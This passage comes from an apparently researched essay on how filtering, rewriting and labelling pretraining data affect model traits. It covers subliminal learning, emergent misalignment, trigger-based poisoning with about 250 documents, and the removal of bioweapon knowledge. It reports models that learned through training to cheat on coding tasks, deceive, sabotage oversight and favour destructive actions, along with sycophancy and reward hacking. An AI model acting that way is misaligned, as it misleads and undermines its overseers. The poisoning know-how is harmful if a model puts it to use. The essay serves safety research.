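*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's parameters.

The effect can be large for more worrying traits. Askin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from a misaligned copy of itself (the teacher), after filtering out any that looked misaligned. The student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6%, compared with 83.3% for the teacher. Training on answers to mathematical problems raised the rate only to 25.6%, even with about six times as many examples. The student also became misaligned when it wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored each token, a method that developers increasingly use.

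### Would the same happen in pretraining?

In these experiments, the bad or altered examples make up much or all of a short final stage of training. In pretraining, they would be extremely rare. If each of Betley's 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, they would make up one millionth of a three-trillion-token corpus like Dolma. Being this rare wouldn't by itself make them harmless, since 250 planted documents, at a similar share of the training data, were enough to teach a 13-billion-parameter model to respond to a trigger.

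A more important difference is that pretraining text has many authors. Web crawls already contain a lot of insecure code, and a model can reduce its loss by learning which programmers write it and where, without learning anything about an AI assistant. In fine-tuning, the same assistant gives every answer, so whatever the model learns about the author applies to the assistant that users later talk to. This would also explain why Vetter's human-written documents had so little effect.

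Dubiński and colleagues think that bad examples diluted with harmless ones are more likely to cause conditional misbehaviour than general misbehaviour. In an earlier experiment that they describe, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When a question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and otherwise it behaved normally. Ninety examples were enough to cause this, but they made up 3% of the data, and the model saw each one seven times.

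In the most direct test of pretraining data so far, Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on an artificial language whose tasks had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. They then trained it to give the aligned answers, before fine-tuning it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area. When the misaligned share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread to other subject areas roughly doubled for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but barely changed for the easiest. Pretraining data can therefore affect how far later misalignment spreads, but we can infer little about rare content from shares this high.

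Removing one kind of rare content doesn't seem to prevent broad misalignment. Tice and colleagues pretrained a model on data filtered to contain little about AI, and it still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad data, as their other models did. We would expect this if the relevant characters come from villains and sarcastic writers in general. The obvious next test is to pretrain models with and without the documents that Vetter and colleagues found in their search, but they could not afford to run it.

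Dilution should be a greater obstacle for subliminal learning. AI-written text on the web comes from many models, whose quirks may partly cancel out, and transfer is weakest between unrelated models. The risk is greater when developers train a new model on the output of a closely related one, as OpenAI did when it passed on the goblin quirk.

Some experts doubt that emergent misalignment matters much in practice. In the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that the effect will rarely happen by accident, because fine-tuning on secure code and other harmless data almost never causes it. He adds that people with bad intentions can already fine-tune a model to misbehave, so it gives them no new dangerous capabilities.

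The second point seems right, but the first assumes that developers know when their training rewards bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that datasets can contain undetected errors, and that models can find ways to cheat on tasks humans can't check well. When they trained a model that cheated on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious.

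## What each pattern implies for filtering training data

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents that show an unwanted trait, and a filter removes 90% of them. The trait may almost disappear from the model's output, become ten times rarer or stay as common as before, depending on how the output relates to the training data.

### What removing 90% of the examples achieves

If the model mirrors its data, filtering out 90% of the examples of a trait will make the model show it about a tenth as often, provided the removed examples are representative. If the filter catches crude insults but misses subtle ones, the model will keep producing subtle insults at nearly the old rate.

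If a model's output of a passage grows with the cube of the number of copies in its training data, as Kandpal and colleagues found, cutting every passage from ten copies to one would reduce copying to $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of its original level. Removing nine out of ten passages completely, while keeping all ten copies of each remaining passage, would remove just as many examples but reduce copying only tenfold, because the cube rule applies to copies of the same passage.

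If a fixed number of documents is enough to teach a behaviour, filtering may achieve nothing. In the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents taught models to respond to a trigger, but 100 did not. If the training data contained 100,000 such documents, a filter that removed 90% of them would leave 10,000. The filter would have to remove more than 99.75% to leave fewer than 250, and 99.9% to leave 100.

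Thresholds can also help the developer. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, reducing each person's share of the training tokens by a quarter cut recall from about 80% to 0.5%. However, larger models learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues estimate that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, so a developer would have to remove about 93% of the mentions just to offset the increase in size.

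The arithmetic is different again when a trait belongs to one kind of context. Suppose that context makes up 2% of the corpus and shows the trait 90% of the time, so the trait makes up 1.8% of the corpus and the harmless remainder of the context 0.2%. Removing 90% of the bad documents leaves 0.18%, and the trait's rate within the context becomes

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 0.2} \approx 47\%.$$

The trait is now ten times rarer overall, but a user whose prompt creates that context will still see it about half as often as before. If the filter removes documents by topic, whether or not they show the trait, the rate within the context stays at 90%.

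Filtering pretraining text may also do little if later training rewards the trait. In the earlier example of preference training, an answer that 70% of raters prefer rises from a probability of 1% to 98%. If filtering first cuts the starting probability to 0.1%, the answer still reaches 83%. Filtering helps much more when the preference is weak. If only 60% of raters prefer the answer, it reaches about 5% with filtering and 37% without.

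| Pattern | Trait left after removing 90% of examples | Behaviour with evidence for the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Output mirrors the data | 10% | Men and women in GPT-2's unprompted text |
| Output grows with the cube of repetition | 0.1% | Copied passages |
| A few hundred documents are enough | Up to 100% | Responses to planted triggers |
| Each item needs a minimum share of the data | All or almost none | Recall of facts, especially in small models |
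| The trait belongs to one context | About half, if the prompt supplies the context | Toxic text after toxic prompts |
| A reward favours the trait | 15–85% in the two examples above | Goblins and, less certainly, "delve" |

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one rewarded trait, sycophancy, which is the habit of agreeing with users to please them. In their experiments, it came from the preference data as a whole rather than from any single example, and methods that changed only the data failed to prevent it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that first learned a good character and were then rewarded for bad behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks. Some effects of the character training survived, but the models still learned the rewarded behaviour.

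A filter also can't remove a trait that is invisible in the text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models that learned a preference for destructive actions from a teacher's harmless-looking examples. An AI auditor read the 1,200 examples and removed one. The students' average score for the preference rose from 35.5% before this check to 41.8% after it. The rise is probably due to chance, since results varied widely between training runs, but the check clearly didn't remove the preference.

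### How much real filters catch

Filters for toxic text catch far less than 99.75% of it. In Mendu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages and Perspective API caught 51%. Out of 100,000 toxic pages, GPT-4o would miss 21,000 and Perspective API would miss 49,000. Four filters that each catch 79% would together miss only about 200 if their misses were independent, but filters probably tend to miss the same difficult texts.

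A broad enough word list can catch nearly every relevant document, but it also produces many false positives. The list that Tice and colleagues used for text about AI caught all 230 relevant documents in a labelled set, but this doesn't show that its recall is 99.75%. A filter that misses 1.3% of relevant documents has about a 5% chance of catching 230 out of 230, and it would leave 1,300 of every 100,000 in the training data. To show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 99.75%, a developer would need a filter to catch all of about 1,200 labelled examples.

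In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on the same web text. They searched five samples of about 100,000 English pages for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted these people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

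| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
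| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful text and mostly removed women's names more often than men's. Stranisci and Hardmeier correctly conclude that such filters make women's underrepresentation worse, but the overall effect is small. Women received 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, and even the Shutterstock list, which removed the most, lowered this only to about 21.2%. The losses were concentrated in particular groups. Among the Western women whose names these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The study counted only named individuals, so it doesn't measure how much other text about women or minorities the filters removed.

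The filters flagged different text as harmful. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words, while the five most frequent matches for HateBase included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. If all the sentences that either classifier flagged were harmful, FastText would have caught about 69% of them and Profanity-check about 56%.

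The last two filters in the table select for quality by keeping text that resembles a trusted source. They removed a lot of text but were bad at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText version discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those the other filters had flagged, so harmful sentences became about 26% more common in the remaining text. A model that mirrored the filtered data would become more toxic, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filtering raised toxic output.

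### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works best on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a test of related but less dangerous biology.

The team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, replacing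 the documents they had removed.

On a version of the test that scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training protection but had no effect on the filtered models.

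O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone who can run them could cheaply run a few thousand more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though their material is relatively harmless.

The filter offered little protection when a prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations on dangerous subjects, helped against such prompts. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such passages together.

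Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. After they filtered out text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. They chose a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss on harmless tests. The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents was unhelpful on real ones. When the team added it as a second step, the filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge.

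Removing whole documents can discard useful text, because a page about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also harmed the model's predictions of biology text less.

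The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Each comparison is with unfiltered training, so this doesn't mean that a large filtered model knows less medicine than a small one. Rathi and Radford warn that much more capable models might learn from the few examples that a filter misses. Even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

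### Why dispositions are harder to remove

The results for toxicity look very different. Li and colleagues found that adding 4chan posts to the training data made models easier to detoxify later, so removing toxic text can be counterproductive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because toxicity is a disposition rather than knowledge. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a disposition, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, doesn't depend on precise information.

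If a procedure works at only one of a million possible settings, a model that has never seen the right one has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, and training on more novels or news won't help. Being polite or rude, by contrast, is a choice between two options, and one sentence in a prompt can determine which one the model picks. Even if the worst forums are removed from the training data, the model can still learn how rude people write from fiction, news reports and complaints about rudeness.

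The distinction isn't absolute. A capable model may work out a missing fact from related ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool, so the model would add little. This is less reassuring if the model is better than the person at finding and combining the information.

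Rathi and Radford found a related difference when they taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. They suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, not understand medicine. This doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic sentences mostly use words that also appear in harmless text. The result also depended on the filtering method, as the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

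Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character, including removing stories about misaligned AI. The evidence so far only modestly supports this. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, filtering out text about AI helped base models much less than adding documents about well-behaved AI did, and filtering didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Rewriting and labelling instead of deleting

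In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to use harmful text instead of deleting it. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model rewrote mildly harmful pages with added context, for example as a lecture or a conversation between parent and child. These rewrites were part of a set of 100 billion synthetic tokens. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics.

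All the models then received safety training, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematical problems, which often weakens safety training. The table shows how often the models complied after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
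| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Ethics articles also added | 20.0% |
| Harmful text also labelled | About 8% |

Deleting everything except the safest pages made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful requests and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. But the difference is only five points, and training on a narrower range of text could also have contributed. The later gains are larger. In terms of matched base rates, the refusals matter because they supply examples of what should follow a harmful request, which deletion can't do.

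The team labelled harmful text by inserting a special warning marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. When the model writes, the software can then check how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation, and discard the half of the continuations where it is most likely. Labelling therefore changes how the system generates text as well as what the model learns. The timing of labelling also mattered, and the compliance rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only in fine-tuning.

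O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The filtered models were also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour. This supports the view that deleting data protects against unwanted knowledge better than against unwanted dispositions, though the two projects also used different models and filters.

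### The case for each method

The case for filtering is strongest for models with public weights. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that co-led the study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can work only if users must access the model through the developer's monitored service. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals, but can't easily add knowledge it never learned.

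Filtering takes little compute, but changing the filter means pretraining again, and every false positive removes useful text. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that a word list used to remove weapons research could also remove mentions of a historical event, and that better classifiers make it easier to remove whole viewpoints. If someone filters a public dataset this way, developers who use it may pass on the omissions without knowing.

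Adding good examples works well when a trait belongs to one kind of context. In the example where the context makes up 2% of the corpus, multiplying the good documents by ten lowers the trait's rate to 47%. Removing 90% of the bad documents has the same effect, because either change divides the odds by ten. The good documents started at 0.2% of the corpus, so the developer would only have to add text equal to 1.8% of it, and wouldn't have to find the bad documents.

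Tice and colleagues argue for this approach. They found that combining filtering with aligned-AI documents worked about as well as using the documents alone. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to between 45% and 47%, while filtering alone lowered it to 48%. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this may be chance. They still support filtering specific information that could help a model avoid detection, such as how developers monitor its written reasoning.

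Maini and colleagues argue for keeping bad text and adding context or labels, so that a model learns both what harm looks like and how to respond to it. Their models did about as well on standard ability tests as models trained on ordinary web text, but generating 100 billion tokens is expensive. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic object that a model trained on labelled text still learns its content, which users may be able to extract with the right prompt. This is a serious problem for weapons knowledge but much less so for insults, which the model could write anyway.

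### What developers say they do

Developers rarely describe their filters in detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful text from pretraining data in those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models. Many of the other reports gave only general statements. O'Brien and colleagues report that some leading developers have since mentioned such filtering, but none has said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

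Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one of the more specific recent accounts, describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates to limit memorisation, filtering out sexual content, and removing or redacting personal data. Beam's developers leave detection for individual harms to future models and rely on separate safety training in the meantime.

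Other developers also change what they add to the training data or what they reward. Anthropic added stories about well-behaved AIs, and OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins.
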